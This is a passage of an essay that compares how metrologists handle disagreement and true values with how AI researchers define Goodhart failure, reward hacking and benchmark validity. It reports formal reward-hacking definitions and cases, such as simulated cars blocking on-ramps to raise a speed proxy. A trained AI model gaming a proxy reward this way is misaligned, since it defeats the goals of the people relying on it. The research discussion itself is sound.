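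Until 2019 the chain ended at a metal cylinder near Paris, the International Prototype of the Kilogram, whose mass was one kilogram by definition. Metrologists now define the kilogram by fixing the numerical value of the Planck constant, which comes from quantum physics, so any national laboratory with the right equipment can in principle produce its own kilogram. Some use a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force. Others calculate the mass of a very pure silicon sphere from its volume, the spacing of its atoms and the mass of each atom, and add an allowance for its surface layers.

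Even the best metal standards can change when people handle them. *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) describes how BIPM checks for this using twelve platinum-iridium working standards. BIPM uses six regularly, three once a year to recalibrate those six, and three only once every five years. If handling has changed the six, they will no longer agree with the three that people rarely touch. But if all twelve gained mass at the same rate, comparing them would not reveal the change.

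### Testing whether two results agree

Two laboratories that measure the same object almost never get exactly the same number. To decide whether a difference matters, metrologists divide it by its own standard uncertainty:

ζ = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂² − 2r·u₁·u₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the measured values, u₁ and u₂ are their standard uncertainties, and r is the correlation between them. The term with r is the covariance term, which is zero if the two results share no source of uncertainty. The results have *metrological compatibility* if ζ is no greater than a chosen threshold. VIM3 doesn't give a threshold, but the conventional one is 2. *Combining Results From Multiple Evaluations of the Same Measurand* (Kessel, Kacker and Sommer, 2011) describes the choice as largely a matter of agreement, because a high threshold hides small real differences and a low one makes laboratories investigate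 differences that are only noise.

Suppose one laboratory reports a mass of 100.0012 g with u = 0.0003 g, and another reports 100.0021 g with u = 0.0004 g. They differ by 0.0009 g. If the results are independent, the standard uncertainty of the difference is √(0.0003² + 0.0004²) = 0.0005 g, so ζ is 1.8 and the results are compatible. If both laboratories had reported half the uncertainty, ζ would be 3.6 and the same two masses would be incompatible.

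A laboratory can therefore make the test easier to pass by claiming a larger uncertainty, though customers usually want a small one.

Now suppose both laboratories calibrated their balances with the same reference mass, which contributes 0.0002 g to each uncertainty. An error in that mass shifts both results equally, so it can't explain any of the gap between them. The covariance term removes the mass's contribution, which reduces the uncertainty of the difference to 0.00041 g. This raises ζ to 2.2, so the results now fail.

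Finally, suppose the reference mass has an undetected fault that makes both laboratories report 0.005 g too much. They get 100.0062 g and 100.0071 g. The difference is still 0.0009 g.

| Case | Difference (g) | Its standard uncertainty (g) | ζ | Compatible at 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent results | 0.0009 | 0.00050 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Both uncertainties halved | 0.0009 | 0.00025 | 3.6 | No |
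| 0.0002 g of each uncertainty shared | 0.0009 | 0.00041 | 2.2 | No |
| Independent on paper, both 0.005 g too high | 0.0009 | 0.00050 | 1.8 | Yes |

The shared bias is more than twelve times either laboratory's stated uncertainty, but subtracting one result from the other cancels it. As with the two thermometers calibrated against one bad standard, only an independent measurement could reveal it. If a third laboratory with an unrelated reference mass reported 100.0015 g with u = 0.0004 g, its result would differ from each of the others by more than nine standard uncertainties. Even then, metrologists couldn't tell from the results alone whether the first two laboratories or the third had made the mistake.

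When results fail the test, VIM3 offers two explanations: at least one measurement is wrong, perhaps only because its uncertainty is too small, or the object changed between measurements. Kessel and colleagues think the cause is often an influence missing from the uncertainty budget. Some pairs will also fail by chance. Ten laboratories make 45 pairs, and if errors are normally distributed and the uncertainties are correct, about two of those pairs would fail. Kessel and colleagues are therefore too strict when they argue that every pair should pass if every laboratory has done its work properly, but they are right that somebody should look for a cause before attributing a failure to chance.

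### Ten laboratories weigh a kilogram

National laboratories hold formal *key comparisons* to find out how well their measurements agree. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest one for the kilogram. Six institutes used Kibble balances, China's used a related device called a joule balance, and three used silicon spheres. Each determined the mass of one or two standards and sent them to BIPM, whose staff weighed all eighteen against one of BIPM's own. For this purpose, BIPM's standard had to be stable, but its assigned value didn't have to be accurate, because an error in that value would have shifted all the results equally.

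The organisers combined the results into a reference value, a mean that gives more weight to laboratories with smaller uncertainties. They then calculated each laboratory's *degree of equivalence*, which is its deviation from the reference value together with the expanded uncertainty of that deviation. The Swiss laboratory had the largest deviation, 40 µg below the reference value, but this was well within the expanded uncertainty of 108 µg. The Canadian laboratory was only 20.2 µg above the reference value, but its deviation slightly exceeded the expanded uncertainty of 19.8 µg.

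The Canadian figure also shows why the covariance matters. The laboratory's own standard uncertainty was 11.8 µg and the reference value's was 6.4 µg. The Canadian result supplies nearly 30% of the weight in the mean, which moves the reference value towards it. The standard uncertainty of the deviation is therefore found by subtracting the squares, which gives 9.9 µg, or 19.8 µg at k = 2. Adding the squares, as if the two values were independent, would give a standard uncertainty of 13.4 µg.

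To test the whole set, the organisers divided each laboratory's deviation by that laboratory's uncertainty, squared the result and added up the ten squares. The total was 5.5, well below the limit of 16.9 for a consistent set. Kacker and colleagues object to such tests, which go back to the physicist Raymond Birge in 1932, because the tests treat a standard uncertainty as if it described only random scatter between repeated measurements. They prefer to test compatibility pair by pair, though they concede that the old and new tests don't conflict for any two results.

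Metrologists can find a discrepancy without being able to identify its cause, as happened with one Chinese standard. The laboratory sent two masses, and its offsets from BIPM's values for the two differed by 195 µg. Its staff checked their work and found nothing wrong. One mass might have changed after they measured it in the joule balance, but nobody could establish that, and the laboratory agreed to withdraw the result.

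The German laboratory, PTB, did find a fault in its measurements. In the previous comparison, in 2021, its result was 50 µg below Canada's. The standard uncertainty of that difference was 18 µg, so ζ was 2.8 and the two results were incompatible. PTB then investigated the X-ray equipment it used to measure the surface layers on its silicon spheres and found that the analysis had overestimated the background signal, which made the layers seem about 14 µg too light. In the latest comparison, the gap between the two laboratories was 28 µg and ζ was 1.6. PTB's result had moved by 28 µg relative to BIPM's standards, so the fault explains about half of the movement.

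Taiwan's laboratory also used a silicon sphere, but it took the sphere's volume, atomic spacing and molar mass from measurements by Germany's PTB. PTB had also calibrated the reference samples that the Taiwanese laboratory used for surface analysis. Agreement between the German and Taiwanese results would therefore be weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between either of them and a Kibble balance.

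### An agreed value for the kilogram

Customers need a mass calibrated in Ottawa to match one calibrated in Berlin, even while the two national laboratories disagree. In 2017, the eight available measurements of the Planck constant differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. The international committee for mass therefore asked laboratories that could produce their own kilogram to base calibration certificates on an agreed *consensus value* instead until their results became consistent.

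BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) gives the mass of the old prototype kilogram as 1 kg − 12 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg. The prototype's mass used to be exactly 1 kg by definition. The new consensus value took effect on 1 March 2026. A national laboratory whose mass scale still follows the prototype has to lower its values by 12 µg, and one that already used the 2023 consensus value has to lower them by 5 µg. NIST tells calibration laboratories to mention the consensus value when they state their traceability.

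The committee averaged the reference values of the last three comparisons, which were 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 µg below the prototype's scale, and got −14.9 µg. But the previous consensus value was −7 µg, and the committee's rules allow it to limit each change to 5 µg to avoid sudden jumps in the world's mass scale. It applied the limit and set the new value at −12 µg.

So the committee knowingly chose a value about 3 µg away from its own best average. It also chose an uncertainty of 20 µg, as typical of a mature experiment, although the statistical uncertainty of the average was only 4.7 µg. These choices make more sense if the consensus value is a reference that people have to share and that mustn't be badly wrong, rather than simply an estimate of the truth. The 3 µg difference is small compared with the 20 µg uncertainty.

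Under this arrangement, a laboratory may have to issue certificates that disagree with its own equipment, even when it trusts that equipment. Canada's Kibble balance gives masses 9.5 µg above BIPM's scale and the consensus value gives masses 12 µg below it, so the mass on a certificate that follows the consensus is 21.5 µg lower than Canada's own measurement.

### Dark uncertainty and the gravitational constant

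Independent results often disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow, for reasons nobody can find. The missing part of the uncertainty is called *dark uncertainty*. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) credits the term to the chemists Thompson and Ellison. Dark uncertainty doesn't appear in any laboratory's uncertainty budget, and people notice it only when they compare independent results.

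The best-known example is G, the Newtonian constant of gravitation, which fixes how strongly two masses attract each other. Because G is a fundamental constant, an incomplete definition can't easily explain why laboratories disagree about it. Merkatas and colleagues compared sixteen measurements and found a standard deviation of 0.00109 (all values of G here are in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²). The median stated uncertainty was 0.00026, so the results were about four times as scattered as a typical laboratory's stated uncertainty would suggest. Rothleitner and Schlamminger (2025), in *Activities of Working Group 13 "Newtonian Constant of Gravitation, G"*, put the spread at about 100 parts per million, compared with 12 for the best stated uncertainties, and found no sign that any one method was responsible.

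Some past errors have been found. A Chinese group had not accounted for the gravity of the air its heavy masses displaced or for the masses' uneven density. Correcting this moved its result from 6.6699 to 6.6723, a change of more than three times the standard uncertainty it first stated. An American group had miscalculated two effects of a swinging weight's rotation, which partly cancelled. BIPM's researchers had accidentally applied one correction twice. None of these errors would have appeared as scatter in the group's own readings.

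The CODATA task group, which recommends values for the physical constants, handles disagreement between measurements by multiplying all their uncertainties by the same factor. For the 2010 adjustment, it multiplied the uncertainties of eleven measurements by 14 (*CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, 2012). For the 2022 adjustment, it multiplied those of sixteen measurements by 3.9 (*CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, 2024). The smaller factor doesn't by itself show that the measurements agree better, because the task group changed its rule for choosing the factor. In 2010 it wanted the highest and lowest results to differ from the recommended value by about twice that value's uncertainty. In 2022 it required each result to differ from the recommended value by no more than twice the result's own enlarged uncertainty.

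Multiplying every uncertainty by one factor doesn't change the weighted mean. It also penalises laboratories that may have done nothing wrong, so Merkatas and colleagues sort the results into groups and give less dark uncertainty to those near the consensus. This is reasonable if the consensus is about right, but if most of the laboratories share a bias, the method will assign the most dark uncertainty to those that avoided it. *Bayesian analysis of systematic errors* (2022) instead assumes that each experiment measures its own value, which differs from the true G by an unknown systematic error. Comparing many experiments then indicates how large these errors usually are. Physicists who work on this problem clearly find the concept of a true value useful, although none of them knows what that value is.

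In the latest attempt to settle the matter, Stephan Schlamminger and colleagues at NIST spent ten years repeating BIPM's experiment with the same torsion balance, in which heavy masses attract smaller ones hanging from a thin metal strip and twist it. NIST announced the result in April 2026 as 6.67387, which is 0.0235% below BIPM's. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020 in its abstract. BIPM's corrected result was 6.67554 ± 0.00016. With either NIST value, the two experiments differ by more than six standard uncertainties, even though they used the same balance. *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* (Science News, 2026) points out that the new value is closer than BIPM's to the one CODATA recommends.

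NIST's results also disagree with one another. The team used copper masses and then sapphire ones, and ran the balance in two modes. In *free* mode it let the strip twist, and in *servo* mode it held the strip still with an electrostatic force. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, lists the four values:

| Masses and mode | G | Standard uncertainty (parts per million) |
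|---|---|---|
| Copper, servo | 6.673642 | 23 |
| Copper, free | 6.674021 | 30 |
| Sapphire, servo | 6.672637 | 38 |
| Sapphire, free | 6.673636 | 94 |

The copper and sapphire servo values differ by about 150 parts per million, or 3.4 standard uncertainties if their errors are independent, although NIST's announcement described the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical. Kumar calculates that the experiment's four results are nearly three times as scattered as their stated uncertainties and correlations allow. For the sixteen older results, the factor is about 3.5, or 3 without BIPM's, so dark uncertainty seems to be about as large within this one experiment as between laboratories.

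Kumar uses the disagreement to look for its cause. A calibration error of a fixed percentage in one mode would produce the same percentage gap between the modes for copper and sapphire. A stray twisting force of fixed size in only one mode would produce a larger percentage gap for sapphire, where the gravitational twist is less than half as strong. The measured gap in G is about 57 parts per million for copper and 150 for sapphire, which suggests a fixed force. This comparison doesn't require knowing the true G, but Kumar has only four pairs of torque measurements, so the result is a lead to follow up.

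A laboratory can also include dark uncertainty in its own uncertainty budget. NIST did this for its Kibble balance, entering 24.3 parts per billion in the 2019 and 2021 kilogram comparisons. After a detailed investigation, it reduced the entry to 8.8 parts per billion.

### How often do later measurements contradict earlier ones?

G might be an unusually difficult case. Several researchers have therefore checked how stated uncertainties in other fields held up.

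The statistician W. J. Youden, in *Enduring Values* (1972), listed fifteen measurements of the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, published between 1895 and 1961. Each of the fourteen values after the first lay outside the limits that the previous researcher had given. Even if those limits extended only one standard uncertainty on either side, a new, equally good measurement should fall outside them about half the time, so Youden should have found about seven cases. He may have picked this series because it was so striking, but the result is hard to explain by chance.

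In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared the best values available in the 1980s with historical measurements of the speed of light and other constants, and with values that expert committees had recommended. They counted a "surprise" whenever the later value fell outside the older result's 98% interval. Surprises were consistently more common than the 2% expected, and Henrion and Fischhoff compared the pattern to the overconfidence that psychologists find when they ask people to estimate uncertain quantities.

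Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, analyzed about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. He compared measurements of the same quantity with one another, so he didn't need to treat any later value as correct. If errors followed a normal distribution and the uncertainties were right, two results would differ by at least five standard uncertainties in fewer than one in a million comparisons. In the worst data, differences this large were up to 100,000 times more common, occurring in roughly one comparison in twenty. Medical researchers generally judged their uncertainties about as well as physicists did.

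The sixteen measurements of G allow a similar check. Their weighted mean is 6.67430. At a coverage factor of 2, about one of the sixteen intervals should miss the true value, but nine of them miss this mean. (The mean isn't the true value, of course. But some of the intervals don't overlap, so no single value could rescue them all.)

Henry Cavendish, unlike some others, was not overconfident. He measured the density of the Earth in 1797 and 1798, and physicists can calculate the gravitational constant, G, from his result. Merkatas and colleagues note that he judged his uncertainty from the full scatter of 23 determinations, about 3.5%, instead of the much smaller uncertainty of their average. His result was within 0.34% of the modern one.

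### Why trust the later value?

Henrion and Fischhoff's method assumes that the newer value is closer to the truth. Youden's list gives reason to be cautious about that assumption, because for over sixty years each new value for the distance to the Sun contradicted the one before it. Researchers do have reasons to prefer later values, but some of those reasons are better than others.

The weakest reason to trust a later result over an earlier one is that its stated uncertainty is smaller. The later result may well be better, but these studies found stated uncertainties to be unreliable. Two 2018 measurements of the gravitational constant, G, made by different methods at the same Chinese institution, had the smallest uncertainties anyone had achieved, about 12 parts per million each. They differed by 2.7 standard uncertainties.

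Agreement between independent methods is better evidence. A Kibble balance depends on electrical measurements and the local strength of gravity, and a silicon sphere depends on counting atoms. It's hard to think of a mistake that would shift both by the same amount. But independence is a matter of degree, as Taiwan's reliance on PTB shows. People can also make results agree by accident. A researcher who gets an unexpected answer will probably look for mistakes until the answer seems right, whereas one who gets the expected answer may stop looking. Schlamminger worried about this, so he asked a colleague to subtract a secret number from the measured weights of some of the masses. In 2022 he was about to open the envelope containing the number when he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He corrected for it without knowing whether this would bring his result closer to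 BIPM's. When he opened the envelope in 2024, the two results didn't match.

The best reason to trust a later value is that somebody has found out what was wrong with the earlier one. Besides getting a new value closer to Canada's, PTB's scientists found a fault in the way they analysed X-ray spectra, estimated its size, and concluded from old data that it had affected their 2019 and 2021 results in a similar way. Other people can check this explanation without knowing the exact mass of anything. However, Canada's result may have prompted the search, and a similar search in Canada might have found a fault there too.

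Nobody has such an explanation for most of the disagreement about G. A physicist can reasonably prefer the NIST value to BIPM's because of the blinding and the newly discovered effects, but can't yet say what BIPM got wrong.

### What agreement between laboratories establishes

The philosopher Eran Tal, in *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* (2011), separates five things people mean when they call a measurement accurate. The two laboratories whose masses were 0.005 g too high are accurate in some of these senses and inaccurate in others.

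| Kind of accuracy | What has to be close | The two laboratories with a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysical | The measured value and the true value | Poor |
| Epistemic | The values people could reasonably attribute to the object, given the measurement | Apparently good, until somebody learns of the fault |
| Operational | The measured value and a value obtained from a standard | Good against the faulty reference mass, poor against a sound one |
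| Comparative | Results from different measuring systems | Good |
| Pragmatic | Any of the above, closely enough for a given use | Depends on the use |

A key comparison directly establishes comparative accuracy, calibration establishes operational accuracy, and an uncertainty budget is a claim about epistemic accuracy. None of them directly establishes metaphysical accuracy, because nobody has the true value to compare with. People infer it, and the inference is only as good as their reasons for thinking that the methods don't share a fault. The same would apply to someone who checked a proxy against a more trusted judge, although neither Tal nor the metrologists draw that parallel.

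Pragmatic accuracy is often the only kind a customer cares about. A shopkeeper weighing flour will never notice an error of 0.005 g in 100 g (50 parts per million), but it is five times the error permitted in a laboratory that certifies masses to within a milligram.

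## Do definitions of Goodhart failure need a true objective?

Most formal definitions of Goodhart failure include a term for the true objective, much as the old formula for measurement error included a term for the true value. But in one of the best-known definitions, "true" is only a label for one of two objectives that differ.

### Where the true objective enters

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a regulator who wants good states of the world but can only act on a measure of them. Their simplest model is:

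M = G + noise

One variant of Goodhart failure uses the equation M = G + noise, where M is the proxy's value in a given state, G is the value of the regulator's "true goal" in that state, and the noise follows a normal distribution. A regulator who keeps only the states with a high M also selects for noise, so G turns out lower than M. In the other variants, the relationship between M and G breaks down at extreme values, or because the regulator intervenes, or because other people game the measure, as the call centre staff did. All the variants need G, because a Goodhart effect is defined as a collapse of the relationship between the proxy and the goal. The equation has the same form as the simplest statistical model of a measurement, in which the measured value equals the true value plus error, though metrologists don't draw the comparison.

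The other main definitions come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

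J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of rewards is hackable if they rank two policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. If the robot gets reward only for cleaning the attic, it prefers that to cleaning the other two rooms. The owner prefers the opposite, so the pair is hackable. If the robot gets reward for the attic and the bedroom, no reversal is possible. The robot then prefers one plan to another only if it cleans more of those two rooms, and the kitchen can make up for at most one room.

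But suppose the robot can also act at random. One policy cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The first policy scores higher on the robot's reward, by 0.6 to 0.5, and the second scores higher on the owner's, by 1.5 to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues proved that this is typical. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorem: if the set of policies is rich enough to allow small adjustments in every direction, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

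Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is counter-intuitive because it is symmetric. If the robot's reward and the owner's reward swap places, the pair is still hackable. The definition therefore requires two objectives that disagree, but neither has to be true. Someone who doubts that true objectives exist could use it unchanged, but they would learn little from it, because two rewards can disagree about policies that training never reaches. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone doesn't establish whether the trained policy does any harm. To establish that, someone has to say which of the two rewards matters.

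Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far the true reward falls once optimisation has gone past its best point:

drop = max J₀(π_λ) − J₀(π₁)

J₀ is the true reward, on a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. The number λ, from 0 to 1, expresses how hard the program optimises the proxy, and π_λ is the policy it arrives at. The drop is the highest value of J₀(π_λ) over all λ minus its value at λ = 1. If the true reward starts at 0.4, climbs to 0.7 and ends at 0.5, the drop is 0.2. A drop occurred in 19.3% of the experiments, which used small simulated worlds.

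In those experiments, Karwowski and colleagues drew two reward functions at random, called one of them true, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. This is a good way to study the mathematics, but the true reward was stipulated, like the 1000.044 mm assumed earlier for the steel rod, and didn't represent anybody's wishes. The 19.3% depends on how they drew the functions, so it isn't an estimate of how often proxies fail in real use.

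Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the optimised policy with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, which excludes absurd proxies such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking then occurs when:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

R is the true reward and π is a policy optimised for the proxy. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. The cars controlled by the program learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved fast while everyone else waited. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380.

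The two definitions can classify the same policy differently. If ordinary behaviour earns a true reward of 0.4, a policy whose true reward climbs to 0.7 and ends at 0.5 has a Goodhart drop for Karwowski and colleagues but isn't reward hacking for Laidlaw and colleagues. Both definitions need a true reward for the comparison. In a test on language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a second, better proxy as the "true" reward. It was a larger reward model, which they chose not to train on directly because they found that it could be hacked too.

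### What recent work assumes

Most work from 2025 and 2026 still assumes a true reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, refer to people's "true, unobservable objectives". *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a "gold reward" as one that perfectly quantifies a user's preferences. In a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define a *proxy gap*:

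Δ = r* − r̃

Here r* is the "true, unobserved objective" and r̃ is the proxy. Apart from the sign, this is the old formula for measurement error, though again the metrology documents don't make this connection. The subtraction is harder to justify for rewards than for lengths. A measured length and a true length are both in millimetres, but rewards often have no natural unit or zero. Adding 10 to every proxy score changes the gap by 10 everywhere without changing the best policy. A definition based on rankings, like the one Wang and colleagues use for a misspecified reward, avoids this problem.

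*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) comes closest to doing without the true objective. It replaces the single proxy with a family of proxies, each with its own data, loss measure and limit on acceptable loss. A developer could check every limit without knowing the true objective. But the paper still defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy, and somebody has to decide which proxies belong in the family.

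### Do human values have a true form?

Some AI alignment researchers think that human values have no unique true form. Nobody can observe a person's values directly, only infer them from what the person does and says. The inference depends on choices that the evidence doesn't settle, such as which circumstances to observe the person in, what to do when they contradict themselves, and how to extend their preferences to situations they have never faced. Different choices lead to different inferred values, and no choice is uniquely correct.

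Suppose a man says he wants to stop smoking but buys cigarettes every Friday. He might have a strong desire to smoke and a habit of saying what his doctor likes to hear, or he might have a strong desire for health and a weak will. Models based on these two explanations predict the same purchases and remarks, but an AI that served the first set of values would order his cigarettes, while one that served the second would hide them.

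On this view, people can only compare one inferred set of values with another. This makes little difference in everyday cases. The call centre manager who didn't foresee the repeat calls was wrong about what the bonus would do, and it is harmless to say that he didn't get what he truly wanted. Problems arise when a powerful optimiser pushes the world into unfamiliar states, where models of a person that used to produce the same results start to produce different ones.

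One reply is that these are difficulties of inference, and a value can exist even if it is hard to infer. This is the earlier distinction between an unknown value and an indeterminate one. The list of choices doesn't by itself show that true values are missing, since the smoker might have a settled preference that a better study of him would reveal. To conclude that he has no true preference, one has to believe that both models would still fit even with complete knowledge of his brain and his life. That is plausible for some of his preferences but much less so for others, such as whether he wants to keep both his legs.

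A second reply is that Goodhart's law serves as an impossibility argument, so people who use it can grant their opponents any assumption, including that true values exist. If optimising a proxy is dangerous even then, the absence of true values is no reason to think a safe proxy can be built.

This reply has a gap, because a theorem that assumes a true reward doesn't apply where there isn't one. But the theorem of Skalse and colleagues holds for any two reward functions, so the warning doesn't depend on a true objective. Suppose a person's values have several acceptable versions, each of which can be written as a reward function and ranks policies differently from the others. A proxy can match the ranking of at most one version. If the program has a rich enough set of policies, the proxy is therefore hackable against every other version, unless the proxy or that version rates all policies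 the same.

The reply is less useful for diagnosis, because anyone who claims that a particular system caused a Goodhart failure last year needs something that the proxy failed to track.

### Is a human objective like a measurand?

Like a measurand, a human objective involves an intention, but it is usually much less well defined. The metrology documents don't discuss objectives, but their treatment of measurands suggests three ways to understand an objective.

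Suppose the call centre manager tries two changes, and both raise the number of finished calls. One is the bonus, and the other is a friendly script for talking callers out of refunds. "Solving customers' problems" could mean any of three things, and an auditor works out the percentage of calls that meet each description:

| What "solved" means | Before | With the bonus | With the refund script |
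|---|---|---|---|
| The connection works by the evening | 70 | 50 | 72 |
| The caller hangs up satisfied | 80 | 60 | 88 |
| The caller gets what the contract promises | 65 | 45 | 52 |

If the objective is *unknown but determinate*, the manager meant one of these (or some definite mixture), even if nobody knows which. The claim that the proxy failed is then either true or false. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats objectives this way, modeling the true reward as a random variable because the AI agent doesn't know what the designer wants, much as an operator assigns a distribution to an instrument's fixed offset. Someone who is 60% sure that the manager meant the contract, and assigns the other 40% to the first two rows, should be 60% sure that the refund script was a failure.

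If the objective is *incompletely defined*, all three descriptions are admissible ways to complete it, just as every place on the uneven sheet gave an admissible thickness. The natural rule, which some philosophers apply to vague statements, is that a claim is true if it holds under every admissible description, false if it holds under none, and otherwise neither. The bonus failed, because results got worse under every description. The claim that the refund script failed is neither true nor false until the manager decides what "solved" covers. Until then, being 60% sure that it failed makes no sense, because there is no fact to be sure of. A cautious manager could still reject the script because results got much worse under one description. Karwowski and colleagues similarly propose a way of training for the worst case when the true reward is uncertain, and the same calculation would work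 for a set of admissible rewards.

This reading depends on limiting the set of admissible meanings. If "the agent finished the call" were also an admissible meaning of "solved", no increase in finished calls could count as a failure on every description. People have to argue about which meanings are admissible, because nothing settles the question the way a micrometer settles the sheet's admissible thicknesses. Laboratories often report the average of a range of thicknesses, but averaging the three rows makes little sense unless somebody first decides how much a working connection is worth in refunds.

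The last option is to define the objective by a *procedure*, as the Rockwell test defines hardness. The company could define a solved problem as one that a panel of five customers, after reading the transcript, votes to call solved. The proxy failed if finished calls went up and the panel's approvals didn't. Anybody can check this by convening a panel, so this is by far the easiest of the three readings to apply. But the panel can then be wrong only by departing from the procedure, for example by skipping pages. A critic who complains that the cheerful script fooled the panel is talking about a different objective and has to define it.

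A panel's votes may not yield the kind of objective that the formal definitions use. Suppose three panel members compare policies A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, the panel prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can reproduce these preferences, because A's reward would have to be higher than itself. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about whether a reward function can fully describe human preferences.

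The second reading seems the most accurate for most important objectives. "Helpful" and "solved" have clear cases at both ends and many cases in between that nobody has settled. The first reading suits the parts of an objective that are ordinary facts, such as whether the connection worked. People often adopt the third because they need an answer by a deadline, which is reasonable as long as they remember that they chose the procedure.

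### True scores and validity

Psychologists have measured badly defined things for over a century, and they also use the word "true". In classical test theory, an observed score equals a *true score* plus an error:

X = T + E

This equation has the same form as the one for a measured length, but T is defined differently. A person's true score is their expected observed score, the average they would get over endless independent repetitions of the same test, without learning or tiring. If a pupil's scores on an arithmetic test would average 71 and she gets 74 today, her true score is 71 and the error is +3. Her errors over all the repetitions would average zero because her true score is defined as the average of her scores.

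The true score is therefore defined relative to a particular test. If the arithmetic questions are wordy, a pupil who calculates well but reads slowly will have a low true score, and E won't include the effect of her slow reading. Whether the test measures arithmetic at all is a separate question, which psychologists call *validity*. They call it *construct validity* when the attribute, such as intelligence or anxiety, is one that nobody can observe directly or define by a simple operation.

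The true score would be useless for detecting Goodhart failure, so it can't replace the true objective, even though it exists whenever the test does. If a school drills its pupils in the types of question most common on the test, their scores rise on every repetition, so their true scores rise too, even if they understand no more arithmetic than before. The failure shows up only as a loss of validity. In the call centre, the expected number of finished calls per hour also really did go up.

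### What AI benchmarks measure

AI developers judge their models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences up to 2024. In 78.2% of the articles, the benchmark's target was defined, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had an uncontested definition. Benchmarks for alignment often had contested targets, such as "harmlessness". Of all the articles, 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

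These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. A second reviewer also coded 46 of the articles, and the two agreed only moderately. But the gap between what the benchmarks' names imply and what their designers had defined is too large to be a result of the coding.

A contested definition makes disagreement between measurements hard to interpret. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. For safety concepts, the rankings often matched only weakly. They explain that a weak match between two benchmarks could mean that at least one is invalid, or that they use different but equally valid versions of the concept. Laboratories that report different lengths for the same rod face the same ambiguity, but they can usually resolve it by checking the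 temperature each used. Few if any benchmarks have been properly validated, so there is no trusted one to compare the others with.

The comparison can still expose a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. One score from BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, ranked the models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do. A company that trained its models to raise this score might get better reasoning and mistake it for fairness. According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only bias score that companies report for new commercial models.

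*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a scheme from social science, by Wallach and colleagues, for writing better definitions. It separates a *background concept*, the loose set of meanings people attach to a term, from a *systematised concept*, the explicit definition somebody chooses for a purpose. A software engineer and a cognitive scientist may both want to test "mathematical ability", but the engineer cares about correct answers in an application and the scientist about similarities to human thinking. Each needs a different definition, and designers can only validate a benchmark after choosing one. Choosing a systematised concept amounts to completing the definition of a measurand.

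The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of AI safety research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, calls for metrology that would make risk assessments precise and repeatable. It separately defines validity as how well a tool measures what it claims to measure. A test can be repeatable without being valid. For example, ten laboratories could get identical harmlessness scores for a model from a test that mainly detects polite refusals.

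*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes a more ambitious programme, still only in outline, that combines metrology and psychometrics with two branches of mathematics. One of these, the representational theory of measurement, sets conditions that a relation such as "at least as capable as" must satisfy before numbers can represent it. For example, if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. The panel with the circular votes would fail this test, and its members would learn that they had no single scale to optimise, but the test would not show them which scale they should want. Perrier acknowledges that attributes such as fairness and alignment are at best "partially overlapping or ill-defined".

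## Can Goodhart failure be defined against a reference evaluator?

People can define Goodhart failure without a true objective by checking the proxy against a *reference evaluator*, a human or machine judge that they trust more than the proxy. Several experiments already do this. It is hard to explain, however, why the reference deserves more trust.

VIM3's three approaches to true values each suggest a definition, though this translation is an outsider's analogy that metrologists have not proposed.

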